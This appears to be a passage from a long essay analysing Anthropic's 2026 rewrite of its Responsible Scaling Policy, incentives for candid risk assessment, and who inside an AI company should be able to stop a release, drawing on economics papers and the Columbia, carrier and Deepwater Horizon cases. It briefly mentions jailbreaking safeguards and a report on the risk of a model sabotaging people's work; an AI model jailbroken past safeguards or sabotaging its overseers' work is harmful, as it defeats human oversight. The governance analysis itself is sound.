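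Forty hours is still not much for a determined group. The protection is probably worth more against the novices ASL-3 was meant to stop, who may lack the skill to find a jailbreak or to tell whether the model's answer is correct. Even so, Habryka's objection exposes a gap in the case for binding rules. A company can organise several departments around a rule and comply fully, yet reduce the danger only slightly if the rule targets the wrong thing. Karnofsky similarly worries that Anthropic, by concentrating on protecting model weights, neglected many smaller security improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks.

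### Objections to dropping the pause commitment

Habryka's main complaint about the 2026 rewrite is that Anthropic broke a promise. He says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding and that he should hold the company to its thresholds. He cites an exchange in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, insisted that the policy clearly set out when the company would pause. Hubinger replied that he had been describing what the policy required at the time, and that whether Anthropic might change it was a separate question. Habryka compared this to a website that assures users its privacy policy forbids sharing their messages, then changes the policy and shares them.

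Karnofsky points out that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy and included an escape clause. He accepts that there is probably some truth in the complaints, but says he has seen few details of who promised what, or who made important plans as a result. It is reasonable to ask for those details before deciding how much harm the change did. According to Williams and Freund, many people thought the pause commitment was binding, and Anthropic failed to correct them. Anthropic called the policy a public commitment in its opening summary and put the escape clause in a footnote, which helps explain why people had that impression.

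The rewrite also showed that a rule does little to bind a company that is free to change it. The old commitments did slow the company down. Karnofsky began pushing for the new policy in February 2025, and it took a year of what he calls long and effortful work. But the people the commitments were meant to restrain could still remove them.

Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal to the outside world that Anthropic considered the risks serious, and might have prompted governments and other companies to act. They expect a much weaker reaction if Anthropic publishes a report admitting that the risk is unacceptably high but releases the model anyway. Karnofsky thinks a pause in the current political climate would make Anthropic look deluded and help its competitors raise money and recruit staff. He adds that a company calling for a general slowdown may have more influence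 if it is winning the race.

Williams and Freund ultimately preferred the rewrite to the alternatives. If Anthropic had kept the commitment and paused, it would have fallen behind. Using the escape clause instead would have given it a reason to understate how much its own models added to the risk. They thought dropping the commitment openly was more honest, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely.

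Anthropic can still choose to pause, as it made clearer in the April revision. But apart from the two commitments that depend on its competitors, it no longer specifies in advance what would make it pause.

Karnofsky had admitted to feeling pressure to find that models lacked dangerous abilities. A commenter on his post, aysja, argued that this cast doubt on whether Anthropic could govern itself at all. In aysja's view, the company had responded by removing the consequence of finding such abilities, but commercial pressure would only grow as models became more powerful. The commenter added that if nobody could measure the risk well enough to set clear limits, that was a reason for more caution. Karnofsky replied that the pressure was psychological and did not come from executives. He wrote that people often feel pressure not to admit mistakes, and that this does not mean the system they work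 in has failed.

His reply answers any suggestion that managers ordered staff to reach a convenient result. But a binding gate is meant to protect against ordinary human weakness as well as bad orders. The old policy could not fully do this either, because Anthropic's own staff decided whether a model had crossed a threshold. The objection is therefore at least as strong a reason to give that decision to someone outside the company as it is to bring back the pause. Mowshowitz reports Peter Wildeford's argument that if Anthropic does not meet the standards it recommends to the whole industry, at least while it is ahead, its experiment in self-governance has largely failed.

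### The LeCun test

In *The Checklist* (2024), Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, proposed judging such policies by imagining that another company adopts a copy as binding and puts someone in charge who thinks the dangers of advanced AI are mostly nonsense. If the policy is well written, the company should still behave safely, or at least fail in a way everyone can see. Bowman called this the LeCun test, after Yann LeCun, an AI researcher known for rejecting warnings of catastrophe. Bowman compared such a policy to a common cybersecurity standard, which gives a company some real protection even if its managers never expect an attack.

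Suppose that both the chief executive and the RSO at a company using Anthropic's July 2026 policy were sceptics of this kind. They would have to publish a risk report every three to six months, and outsiders would notice if they missed one. They would also have to keep the ASL-3 protections, which outsiders could test by trying to jailbreak the models. But they would decide for themselves whether the risk assessment was adequate. If AI progress doubled in speed, they could attribute the increase entirely to extra computing power and conclude that the company had not reached the threshold for automated research. The outside review that Anthropic requires for heavily redacted reports on such models would then not begin automatically, though the LTBT could still request one.

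The old policy would also have let a sceptic deny that a model had crossed a threshold. It was stricter only after someone admitted the crossing, because the company then had to have the matching safeguards in place. To pass the test, a policy needs conditions that a sceptic cannot easily explain away, such as a fixed number of attempts, or a judge the sceptic does not control. OpenAI's 30-minute rule comes closer, since work is supposed to stop unless staff can show that an alarm is false. The rule would still depend on how readily staff dismissed alarms.

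Karnofsky rejects the idea behind the test, though he does not name it. He does not think companies should write these policies to improve safety even where nobody values it, because no one understands the risks well enough to write such detailed rules without making them too rigid. He thinks the policies depend on having some staff who take them seriously, and that outside pressure should focus on what companies actually do. Bowman also warned that a rule that was too strict could cause an unwarranted pause and damage the company's credibility, and that one that was too detailed too early could commit staff to "needless costly busywork".

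He also expected that for more capable models, Anthropic would have to replace detailed tests with safety cases. Anthropic now similarly recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" that they have controlled each risk. Mowshowitz asks who decides whether an argument is strong enough. He writes that even readers who trust Anthropic to judge its own arguments may not trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI to judge theirs. He acknowledges that a government with the power to reject these arguments could use that power to pressure companies for other reasons, and wants more concrete requirements until there is a process that people can trust. Anthropic recommends that third parties eventually decide which arguments are adequate across the industry. Under its current policy, outside reviewers can publish their disagreement with a risk report but cannot stop a release.

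## The case for candid risk reports without automatic penalties

In arguing for the 2026 rewrite, Karnofsky says he expects the people who assess risk to feel pressure to avoid any conclusion that would halt the company's work. He prefers a report that describes the danger frankly and does not automatically halt work.

### How a pause could distort an assessment

The argument in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* concerns two of the highest thresholds in Anthropic's old policy. A model would cross one if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the other if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic expected both to require ASL-4 security. By early 2026, its leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of crossing these thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build defences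 against state-backed hackers in that time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar.

He also thought that a pause by Anthropic alone would do the public little good, since its competitors would carry on. He described pressure to conclude that a model lacked the ability or that the safeguards were on track to be strong enough, either of which would avoid a pause.

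Such pressure can affect even a sincere assessor. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a model has crossed a threshold, but has to answer yes or no. If missing a real danger would be nine times as bad as raising a false alarm, it makes sense to say yes whenever the chance is above 10 per cent (1 ÷ (1 + 9)), so the assessor says yes. Now suppose that a yes leads to a long pause, which makes a false alarm as bad as a missed danger. The cut-off rises to 50 per cent (1 ÷ (1 + 1)), so the assessor says no on the same evidence.

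The figures are invented, but they show why Karnofsky wants to separate the description of a risk from what happens as a result. In a risk report, the assessor can state the 30 per cent and leave the executives to decide what to do about it. The public and the board then learn what the assessor believes, even if they disagree with the executives' decision.

Williams and Freund describe the same perverse incentive and largely agree with Anthropic's reasons for the change. But the evidence that the incentive affected any assessment is weak and rests on Karnofsky's account of how the work felt. If he is right that Anthropic's judgments were reasonable, the old policy had not yet distorted the results, and his argument is largely a forecast that the harmful effects would grow as models became more capable.

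### The grey zone

The pressure matters most when the evidence could support either answer. In Karnofsky's "grey zone", a company can no longer make a good case that the risk is low but cannot yet persuade most people that it is high. He expected Anthropic to remain there for a long time.

Under the old policy, if Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. In a footnote, the company anticipated a substantial period in which models would not be demonstrably close to a threshold but it could not rule out the risk. The rule was workable when the next step was ASL-3, whose requirements Anthropic could meet, but once the next step was ASL-4, the same uncertainty could have meant a pause of several years.

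Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea behind these policies in 2023. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold that companies would cross early enough to prevent significant risk but late enough to have a realistic chance of persuading governments to act.

In biology, for example, it can be hard to leave the zone. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, but a model that answers biology questions well might still be little help to a novice in a laboratory. An extensive laboratory trial that the company supported did not settle the question, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

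If a trial takes nine months and the company releases a new model every three months, a reassuring result will apply to a model three generations old. An alarming result would stay relevant for longer, because the newer models are probably at least as capable. Slow studies are therefore more useful for establishing a danger than for ruling one out, and a company that waits for them to clear its latest model may wait indefinitely.

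Assessors can explain all this in a candid report, whereas a threshold rule makes them declare the threshold either crossed or not crossed. But under the old rule, uncertainty counted against the company. Since the rewrite, it delays a release only if executives decide it should, and they are under commercial pressure to go ahead. Someone who thinks the grey zone will last for years could reasonably consider this the worst time to give up a precautionary rule.

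Karnofsky recognises that his answer depends on the politics of early 2026. He thinks pausing alone could be right in some future circumstances, and has written a private document about what they might be. He did not want to commit Anthropic to a pause in advance because he had very little confidence that he could define those circumstances well.

### Two cases from Anthropic's record

In 2024, for example, Anthropic lengthened its three-month testing schedule because the schedule favoured frequent tests over thorough ones. One round of testing had finished three days late, and Anthropic judged that the delay improved it by giving testers time to get better at drawing out the model's abilities. The company still had to record the delay as a failure to meet the full requirements of its policy.

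A rushed test is more likely to underestimate a model than overestimate it, since testers have less time to find the prompts and tools that bring out its full ability. The tester's colleagues in the imagined company made this kind of mistake when they allowed only one attempt. A schedule meant to catch danger early could therefore have helped to hide it. The problem at Anthropic came from the deadline and could occur even if nobody feared a pause. The company solved it by changing the deadline while keeping the duty to test, which suggests that a badly designed rule may only need repair.

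The other case is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that the model had not crossed its AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. But it added that confidently ruling out that capability was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It did not want to rely on those assessments alone, so it published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage people's work. It had promised such a report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

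This is good evidence for the grey zone, but it provides little evidence about the effect of a pause. Under the old policy, crossing AI R&D-4 required ASL-3 security and an "affirmative case", a written argument identifying the main risks from models with the wrong goals and explaining how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. The company did not have to pause if it had both. Karnofsky's complaint was about the two higher thresholds, where the burden was much greater.

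Anthropic may have found it easier to admit its doubts because the consequence was light and it was willing to do much of the required writing anyway. A sceptic could reply that the company avoided declaring the threshold crossed even when the main extra requirement was a document. Anthropic's announcement is consistent with both explanations. Two weeks later, the company replaced AI R&D-4 and the threshold above it with a single, higher one and, as Williams and Freund point out, no longer promised an affirmative case. Karnofsky had been working on the rewrite for a year, so it was not a sudden response to Opus 4.6. But the change meant Anthropic no longer had to make the judgement it had just described as difficult.

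### What replaced the pause

Karnofsky thinks the old list of thresholds and safeguards was meant to recommend what would make AI safe worldwide, provide a framework for public risk assessment, and push Anthropic's staff to build safeguards. He wanted to separate these purposes because a standard that suits the whole world may be far beyond what one company can meet on its own. The recommendations now apply to the whole industry, risk reports contain the assessments, and the Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for the staff.

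In its 2025 report on its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic had to argue that it met a standard, whereas in a risk report it only has to describe the level of risk, whatever it is. Anthropic's current policy commits it to putting significant effort into investigating the case that its models are dangerous. It must acknowledge a significant risk even when its own models add little to the risk from competitors' models. It must also discuss whether it has crossed its thresholds, whether it meets the applicable standards it recommends to the industry, and whether the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic could therefore report that a model has crossed a threshold, that the safeguards fall short of those standards, and that the company will continue anyway.

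The Roadmap is meant to replace the pressure that a pause put on staff to finish the safeguards. Karnofsky thinks a target works best when it is ambitious, achievable and reliably useful. He compares this to running five kilometres, which he does faster when he tries to beat his personal record than when he tries to beat the world record. Strong protection against jailbreaks was ambitious and turned out to be achievable, while the ASL-4 goals were not close to achievable. Usefulness is harder to judge, because a team that makes a model very resistant to jailbreaks on a few topics might have reduced the risk more by protecting a wider range of topics less thoroughly.

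Staff drawing up the Roadmap asked who would have to help with each goal, whether those people thought it was feasible, and when the company might regret promising it. One goal Anthropic lists is to develop a way of attacking its own systems that outperforms the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, which rewards people for finding weaknesses.

Karnofsky expects employees to work towards these goals because missing them would embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and affect performance reviews. He has therefore kept a penalty but attached it to failing to do safety work, which is sensible because a tester can then report an alarming ability without making a colleague miss a goal. Employees may still be too quick to declare a goal met if their own reviews depend on it, and a company that chooses its own targets can choose easy ones. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic also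 commit to minimum staffing or investment for the Roadmap's goals. The number of people working on a research project is harder to exaggerate than its progress.

### Reasons to understate risk that remain

Removing the automatic pause takes away only one reason not to admit danger. Karnofsky relies on embarrassment to make the Roadmap work, but a company may also be embarrassed to report that its models are dangerous. If embarrassment is strong enough to make several departments cooperate on safeguards, it may also be strong enough to make a company remove an awkward sentence from its risk report.

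A frank report may also lead to regulation. Karnofsky would welcome some regulation, since he thinks governments should conclude that they cannot leave the problem to the companies. But the executives who approve a report might expect a regulator to start with the company that has just admitted to a high risk, so they might prefer to wait until competitors have admitted the same.

The risk of lawsuits and lost sales could also discourage companies from writing candid risk reports. If someone used a model to hurt people, the victims' lawyers could cite the report as evidence that the company knew about the danger. A bank choosing between two similar models might avoid the one whose maker had written more about sabotage. These are inferences about what lawyers and customers might do, and their effect on any actual report is unknown. The law can also encourage disclosure, because investors may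 sue a company that hides serious risks from them.

Companies can also avoid an unwelcome finding by changing the definition of a threshold. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that its models would not cross the threshold for automated research if AI progress was constant or slowing, even if progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools. For example, if progress would otherwise have fallen by half and automation made up the whole difference, the models would be doing an enormous amount of research without crossing the threshold. Anthropic explained that it wanted to identify the point at which AI research begins to accelerate itself, and acknowledged that this had proved difficult to define. The explanation is reasonable, but the company still has an interest in how it words the definition, because crossing the threshold can lead to outside review or, in some circumstances,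 a delay.

Williams and Freund object that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, which they compare to "grading its own homework". The old policy had the same problem, but it matters more now that the company relies so heavily on its reports to show that it is behaving responsibly. An assessor with less reason to slant its findings may be more honest, but outsiders still need a way to check them.

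Anthropic must disclose each redaction in the public version of a risk report and aims to give a brief reason for it. An outside reviewer could check whether the missing material changes the conclusion. Karnofsky supports such reviews but was reluctant to require them widely in February 2026. A reviewer would see highly sensitive information, and the company might be unable to answer an unfair criticism without revealing some of it. Independent reviewers are also hard to find, because many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety and could become major donors to the organisations best qualified to review. At the time, Anthropic had completed only a partial pilot, covering one of its four threat models. Karnofsky thought outside review should ideally be required at a somewhat lower level of capability than Anthropic had set, and attributed the high threshold partly to a lack of time.

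Williams and Freund reply that if no suitable reviewers exist, Anthropic could help create them by committing to work with them. METR's later review of the section on automated research showed that outsiders could see non-public evidence and still publish an unwelcome opinion.

Karnofsky accepts that other companies could copy the policy and publish perfunctory reports. He hopes outsiders will compare the reports and put pressure on the companies with the worst ones. Expert readers may do this, but others may compare only the conclusions. If one company investigates thoroughly and reports a substantial risk, while another with a similar model does little testing and reports a low risk, a hurried customer could decide the second company is safer.

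If Karnofsky's argument is right, Anthropic's assessments should have become more candid after February 2026. The company did later tell investors that it had met its threshold for automated research, a statement that would have had much more serious consequences for it under the old policy. But its models had also become more capable, and it may have disclosed this because of its duties to investors, so the statement only weakly supports his view.

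### A smaller consequence instead of none

If a heavy consequence makes people reluctant to report danger, a company can lighten it, but abolishing it requires a further reason. Karnofsky's argument is that people understand the future of AI so poorly that a commitment made now may turn out to be harmful. This is persuasive against committing to a pause that could last for years, but much less persuasive against committing to a second test, because it is hard to imagine Anthropic seriously regretting having run one.

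The old policy contained some lighter measures. If Anthropic could not implement ASL-3 safeguards immediately, its executives could approve faster or simpler measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking certain answers, switching to a less capable model for dangerous subjects, or moving the weights to an isolated network. Anthropic had to withdraw the model or delete the weights only if these measures failed. It also had to pause training equally or more capable models until it met the security standard. When a model was just below a threshold, the RSO could limit its further training.

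In 2024, Anthropic also replaced an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards with a checkpoint. If a model could do a wide range of software tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours, Anthropic would run further tests and prepare safeguards faster. Staff could report that a model had reached the checkpoint without triggering a pause.

Anthropic had not written similar intermediate steps for ASL-4, which it had yet to define in detail. It considered defining the higher levels so that they would be easy to meet, but rejected this because it would undermine the purpose of the policy. It could instead have kept a demanding standard and specified what it would do while it fell short, such as offering the model only to vetted customers and having the board review the decision every month. This would have reduced the penalty for reporting danger without requiring Anthropic to pretend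 that its safeguards were adequate.

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards while it was still unsure whether its models were dangerous, and later described the burden on its operations as reasonable. This suggests that a company will sometimes accept a moderate consequence without proof of danger. It is a single case, and Anthropic was judging itself, but it is evidence against the idea that every automatic consequence will lead staff to conclude that a model is safe.

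In the imagined company, the tester's note could trigger a mandatory two-week review, delaying the release while people outside the launch team repeated the test with ten attempts. When a long pause made a false alarm as bad as a missed danger, an assessor had to be 50 per cent sure before declaring a threshold crossed. If that pause would have lasted a year and the harm from a delay is proportional to its length, a two-week delay does about one twenty-sixth as much harm. The cut-off for reporting a concern then falls to about 4 per cent (1 ÷ 27), or about 7 per cent (1 ÷ 14) if the review would catch only half of the real dangers. At either cut-off, it makes sense to report a fairly small doubt.

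The review would need a rule for inconclusive results. If the release went ahead anyway after two weeks, executives could wait out every warning, and staff might see the review as a formality. An indefinite pause would bring back the original pressure against candid reporting, because everyone would know that an initial report could lead to one. A company could instead limit the model to vetted customers while the doubt remained, and block the release only if there was strong evidence of danger and the safeguards were inadequate.

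Two weeks is long enough to repeat a computer test, but far too short for a laboratory trial like the one Anthropic supported. A short review would therefore help most with mistakes such as the missing attempts, and much less with the grey zone in biology. Someone other than the launch manager would also need to decide when it was complete.

The current policy allows for something similar. Anthropic says it may make sense to add thresholds for automated research that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding safeguards. In his defence of the rewrite, Karnofsky also says a future version may aim for tighter commitments if the old problems seem mostly gone.

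## The case for letting people close to the work decide or stop it

In the imagined company, a two-week review could begin only after the tester's note reached someone who could order it, and anyone along the way could fail to pass it on. Advocates of local authority want the tester, or the tester's team, to be able to act without waiting for anyone more senior.

The people who work with a model every day know which run crashed halfway, which answer surprised them and how hard they tried to get a better one. They leave much of this out of their memos because it is hard to put into words or seemed unimportant at the time. A company can try to pass more of this knowledge up to its executives, or it can give some of the executives' power to the people who have it.

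### Power to release and power to stop

Letting a team release a model is much riskier than letting it stop a release. A mistaken stop causes a delay that an executive can end the next day, but a mistaken release may be permanent, for example if people have downloaded the weights. It is easier to defend letting a team approve small, reversible steps, such as letting ten colleagues try a model.

A company can also choose how much a tester has the power to stop. It might let the tester block a launch, pause a training run, or only hold back a single result until the team has repeated the test. In the imagined company, holding back the result would have been enough, since the team could perhaps have made ten attempts in an afternoon.

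### Who really decides

The person with the right to decide may have little control over the decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a boss can always overrule a subordinate, but a boss who knows little about the options will usually accept the subordinate's proposal for fear of picking something worse, which gives the subordinate real authority without formal authority.

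Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer have formal authority over a risk report. If they had time to read only the summary, the report's drafter would have much of the real authority. Aghion and Tirole expect subordinates to gain real authority when a boss has too many decisions to make, when a decision is urgent, or when several superiors must agree before any of them can intervene. An AI company may face all three conditions in the week of a launch.

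Keeping formal authority at the top can also discourage people from investigating. As an invented example, suppose an executive learns enough to make an independent choice half the time. The team's investigation then matters only in the other half, so finding its preferred option brings the team, on average, 50 per cent of that option's benefit. Now suppose the team has the final say. If it learns nothing, it can still follow the executive's choice when the executive is informed. If that choice is worth 60 per cent as much to the team as its own favourite, the team gets 30 per cent of the benefit without investigating (0.5 × 0.6). Investigating therefore adds the other 70 per cent, compared with 50 per cent when the executive has the final say.

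But the benefit in the model goes to the team itself, and may come from better careers or less work. A product team with the final say might investigate thoroughly to find the quickest route to launch.

Authority also affects what people tell their superiors. Aghion and Tirole find that subordinates may share less with a boss who has formal authority if their goals differ enough from the boss's, because they fear what the boss will do with the information. When the goals are similar, being subordinate can encourage them to share more. Testers have good reason to explain a warning in detail if they expect executives to take it seriously, but they may leave out some details if they expect executives to search them for an argument in favour of release.

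### When an executive should delegate

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that a boss should delegate a decision to a better-informed subordinate, rather than keep it and ask for advice, as long as the conflict between them is not too large relative to the boss's own uncertainty. This suggests that an executive should let the team decide under that condition, even though asking the team for advice seems to combine its knowledge with the executive's wider responsibilities.

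Suppose an executive has to decide how many customers to admit to an early release. The right number is equally likely to be anything from zero to 1 million. The team that tested the model knows the right number but wants to admit *b* million more, perhaps because its members are proud of what they built. The loss is the square of the distance from the right number, measured in millions, so a mistake twice as large is four times as bad.

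If the team decides, it always admits *b* million too many, and the loss is *b*². If it only advises, it has a reason to exaggerate, and the executive knows this and so can believe only broad categories. At *b* = 0.1, the team can credibly report whether the right number is above or below 300,000, but nothing more precise. The executive then admits the middle of the reported range, either 150,000 or 650,000. A team that knows the right number is exactly 300,000 would like to admit 400,000, halfway between those two choices, so it gains nothing by lying.

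*Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) gives the general formula. If the team can send *N* distinguishable messages, the average loss is 1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3. The team can send two such messages only if *b* is below 1/4, and three only if it is below 1/12.

At *b* = 0.1, the executive should delegate, because the average loss is 0.010 if the team decides and about 0.031 if the executive decides using the team's best advice, which has two possible messages. At *b* = 0.3, the executive should keep the decision. The executive cannot believe anything the team says, but ignoring it and admitting 500,000 customers gives an average loss of 0.083, compared with 0.090 under delegation.

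The executive should switch from delegating to deciding alone when *b*, the gap between the team's goals and the executive's, reaches about 0.29. Asking the team for advice is never the best of the three options in this example, because whenever their goals are close enough for the advice to be believable, delegating is better.

Delegation stops being worthwhile at a smaller *b* if the executive knows more. If the executive already knew that the right number was between 400,000 and 900,000, the loss from ignoring the team would be only a quarter as large, and the threshold would fall to about 0.14. Better reports to the executive therefore weaken the case for letting the team decide.

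An executive can also let the team decide up to a limit. The table uses Jain and Roy's formulas to compare this with the other arrangements, including one where a neutral go-between hears the team's information and recommends a choice to the executive.

| Arrangement | Loss at *b* = 0.1 | Loss at *b* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| The team decides | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| The executive decides after direct advice, if believable | 0.031 | 0.083 |
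| The executive decides after advice through a go-between | 0.030 | 0.070 |
| The team decides up to a limit | 0.009 | 0.054 |

The limit gives the smallest loss in both cases. The limit is 900,000 customers when *b* is 0.1 and 700,000 when *b* is 0.3. The team can use its knowledge below the limit, but cannot make the largest releases even larger.

Many companies let managers approve investments up to a certain size. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) finds that such a limit is the best arrangement for almost all common patterns of uncertainty when the manager's interests differ only slightly from the boss's. But a boss can still take back a delegated decision. In the paper's model, a boss who deals with one subordinate after another may choose not to, because overruling one would make later subordinates less willing to reveal what they know. If an AI company promised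 its testers a say and then overruled them before an important launch, they could stop being candid with it for years.

Dessein also found that a boss who keeps a veto is usually worse off than one who delegates fully, unless the conflict is extreme. A team that expects a veto may propose what it thinks will survive rather than what it thinks is right. This finding concerns a boss's veto over an informed subordinate, so it is not an argument against letting an informed tester block an executive's plan.

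These results apply less well when the only choice is whether to release. In *Accept or Reject*, a model of yes-or-no decisions, advice and delegation lead to the same outcome if the boss has no information of their own. The adviser recommends weak projects along with enough strong ones that it is worthwhile for the boss to accept every recommendation. The more the adviser favours acceptance, the more bad projects get through. An executive who delegates a yes-or-no release decision may therefore gain much less than the customer example suggests.

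The example also assumes that the team knows the right answer and that admitting too many customers is no worse than admitting too few. If a release could help someone make a biological weapon, admitting too many could be far worse, and the executive should set a lower cap. In Karnofsky's grey zone, the team may not know the right answer, but it can still know how many attempts it allowed, which is often what an executive most needs to know.

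### How advice breaks down

Advice can fail even when everyone would benefit from it. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) describes a situation in which a boss ignores an adviser's recommendations because the adviser has not investigated, and the adviser does not investigate because the boss ignores the recommendations. Neither can solve the problem by changing alone. Delegating the decision to a team avoids this problem because the team then has a reason to investigate.

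A company can also make advice less believable by publicising what a launch is worth. In Jain and Roy's main example, a manager who benefits from running a larger division wants to expand more than headquarters does, especially when demand looks strong. A study predicting strong demand therefore makes her account of local conditions less credible, even though the study contains no information about them. Similarly, if an AI company told all its staff that a new model would double revenue, executives would have less reason to believe the product team's assurance that the safeguards work.

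### What happens when several people must agree

A company can require approval from both an executive and a team. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compared organisations in which every reviewer must approve a project with organisations in which one reviewer's approval is enough. Requiring every reviewer's approval lets through fewer bad projects, but also fewer good ones.

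Giving several people the power to stop a launch is safer than giving each of them the power to release a model. Suppose three reviewers work independently, and each mistakenly passes a dangerous model 20 per cent of the time. If any of them can release it alone, it gets out 48.8 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8³). If any of them can stop the launch, all three must approve it, and the model gets out only 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2³).

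But people may be less careful when they know that others will check the same model. If each of three reviewers relies on the other two and passes a dangerous model 60 per cent of the time, together they release it 21.6 per cent of the time (0.6³), assuming their mistakes are independent. One careful reviewer would do slightly better. If all three relied on the same misleading summary and always made the same mistake, they would release it 60 per cent of the time. A reviewer who can object but never looks at the evidence adds no protection.

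Extra reviewers also block more safe models. If three independent reviewers each pass a safe model 90 per cent of the time, all three pass it only 72.9 per cent of the time (0.9³). Whether the extra protection is worth blocking more safe models depends on how common dangerous models are and how much harm they would do. If one proposed release in 20 is dangerous, three reviewers are better than one only if releasing a dangerous model is at least 17 times as bad as blocking a safe one. A model that might help kill thousands of people surely meets that threshold, but a small change to a customer service product may not.

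A company could also require two of the three reviewers to approve a model. They would pass 97.2 per cent of safe models, but also 10.4 per cent of dangerous ones. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) studies this choice in general, including how many reviewers to use and how many must agree, given the cost of each review. A majority vote makes sense when the two kinds of error are about equally bad. It would work poorly in the imagined company, where the tester was the only person to notice the problem and would have been outvoted.

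### The pictures of Columbia

In January 2003, engineers at NASA suspected that the space shuttle Columbia was damaged, but could not get the pictures they wanted. A piece of foam had broken off the fuel tank 81 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. The group that examined the launch footage was worried because none of the 12 ground camera sites had a clear image of the impact, and nobody had seen such a large piece of debris strike so late in the ascent (NASA, 2011). But foam had often come loose on earlier flights, and those shuttles had landed safely.

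The group's chair, Bob Page, asked a shuttle manager, Wayne Hale, for pictures of the wing in orbit. Hale knew how to request them from the military and agreed to look into it. Spaceflight Now reports that this was the first of three separate requests and that investigators counted at least eight further missed opportunities to discover the damage.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, asked colleagues whether anyone had an official requirement for pictures of the damage, and ended the effort to get them when she found none. The engineers assessing the damage had sent their request through their own engineering department instead of the mission's chain of command, so managers thought the pictures were something the engineers would like rather than something the mission needed. The engineers also had to show that the damage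 was serious before they could get the pictures they needed to show it.

One engineer, Rodney Rocha, drafted an email calling the refusal wrong and close to irresponsible. He did not send it because, he later said, he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

If the engineers had been able to order the pictures themselves, they would not have needed to persuade anyone, but it is less certain that this would have saved the crew. The board's chairman, Hal Gehman, testified that nobody knew whether pictures would have changed the outcome, according to the reporter Tim Furniss. The board also concluded that the information available during the flight was enough to determine what the foam had done, according to a list of findings published by Spaceflight Now. The engineers might therefore have recognised the danger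 without pictures, and having pictures might not have stopped them from misjudging it.

Spaceflight Now reports that the board recommended NASA make pictures in orbit a standard requirement for every flight. Advocates of binding rules can reasonably cite this as support, since a standard requirement applies even if no engineer is worried enough to ask for pictures.

The Columbia case closely resembles one part of an AI company's work. The engineers wanted more evidence, as the tester wanted a second test, and getting it would have taken little effort compared with the possible harm. But an AI company can usually repeat a test before release, whereas NASA had about two weeks to examine a shuttle already in orbit. The case therefore supports letting testers gather more evidence on their own authority, but it gives much less support for letting them decide what happens afterwards.

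### Stopping work on aircraft carriers and oil rigs

Aircraft carriers are a more encouraging example. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied flight operations on US Navy carriers in the 1980s and reported in 1987 that even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had the right and the duty to suspend flight operations immediately, without asking a superior. Sailors were not punished for a mistaken stop, and officers often praised a correct one in public. The navy gave sailors this power while keeping a strict hierarchy and training them constantly.

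The researchers chose organisations with good safety records and watched how they worked, but did not compare them with similar carriers that lacked the rule. They therefore could not determine how much of the safety came from the right to stop and how much from the training.

Stopping is also easier on a carrier than at an AI company. Anyone standing nearby can see a loose tool on the deck, but a dangerous ability in a model may be visible only to a few specialists. A pilot who has to abort a landing can try again within minutes, while resolving a doubt about a model's abilities can take months. An AI company that delays a release may also lose customers to a rival, a risk the navy does not face when it delays a landing.

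Oil companies use a similar rule called stop-work authority, the right of any worker to halt a task they believe is unsafe. Everyone aboard the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon had this right. On 20 April 2010, the crew ran a pressure test to check whether the well was sealed. The readings were abnormal, but the crew accepted an explanation that made them seem harmless and carried on. The well blew out that evening, killing 11 people. Federal investigators listed the crew's failure to stop work after several warnings among the contributing causes.

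The right to stop was of little use to people who had convinced themselves they were safe. The same could happen in the imagined company if the biologists talked the tester out of the concern. Workers who recognise a danger may also stay quiet if they lack psychological safety, the shared belief that nobody will punish or humiliate them for speaking up.

A company can make the right to stop work easier to use by specifying in advance what justifies a stop. For example, it could tell testers to hold back any result based on fewer attempts than the test plan required. A tester could then act on a count without having to claim that the model was dangerous. OpenAI's 30-minute rule goes further, because an unresolved alarm is supposed to stop the work even if nobody objects. But a rule like this covers only dangers that someone foresaw, and an open-ended right to stop is most valuable for unexpected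 ones.

### Who approves the purchases

*The allocation of authority in organizations* (Bandiera, Khan and colleagues, 2021) describes a large experiment in Pakistan that tested what happens when an organisation gives local staff more power to approve purchases. The researchers worked with the government of Punjab and about 600 officials in 26 districts who bought everyday goods such as paper and pens for public offices. They randomly gave some officials more autonomy, some a bonus for getting good value, some both and some neither. Officials with more autonomy received cash they could spend without prior approval, and the people who checked their other purchases could demand only the documents on a fixed list.

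Autonomy, which took power away from the official who approved purchases, reduced prices by about 9 per cent on its own without reducing quality. The effect was stronger where that official tended to delay purchases until the end of the financial year. Bonuses had little effect overall, but they worked where the official was prompt.

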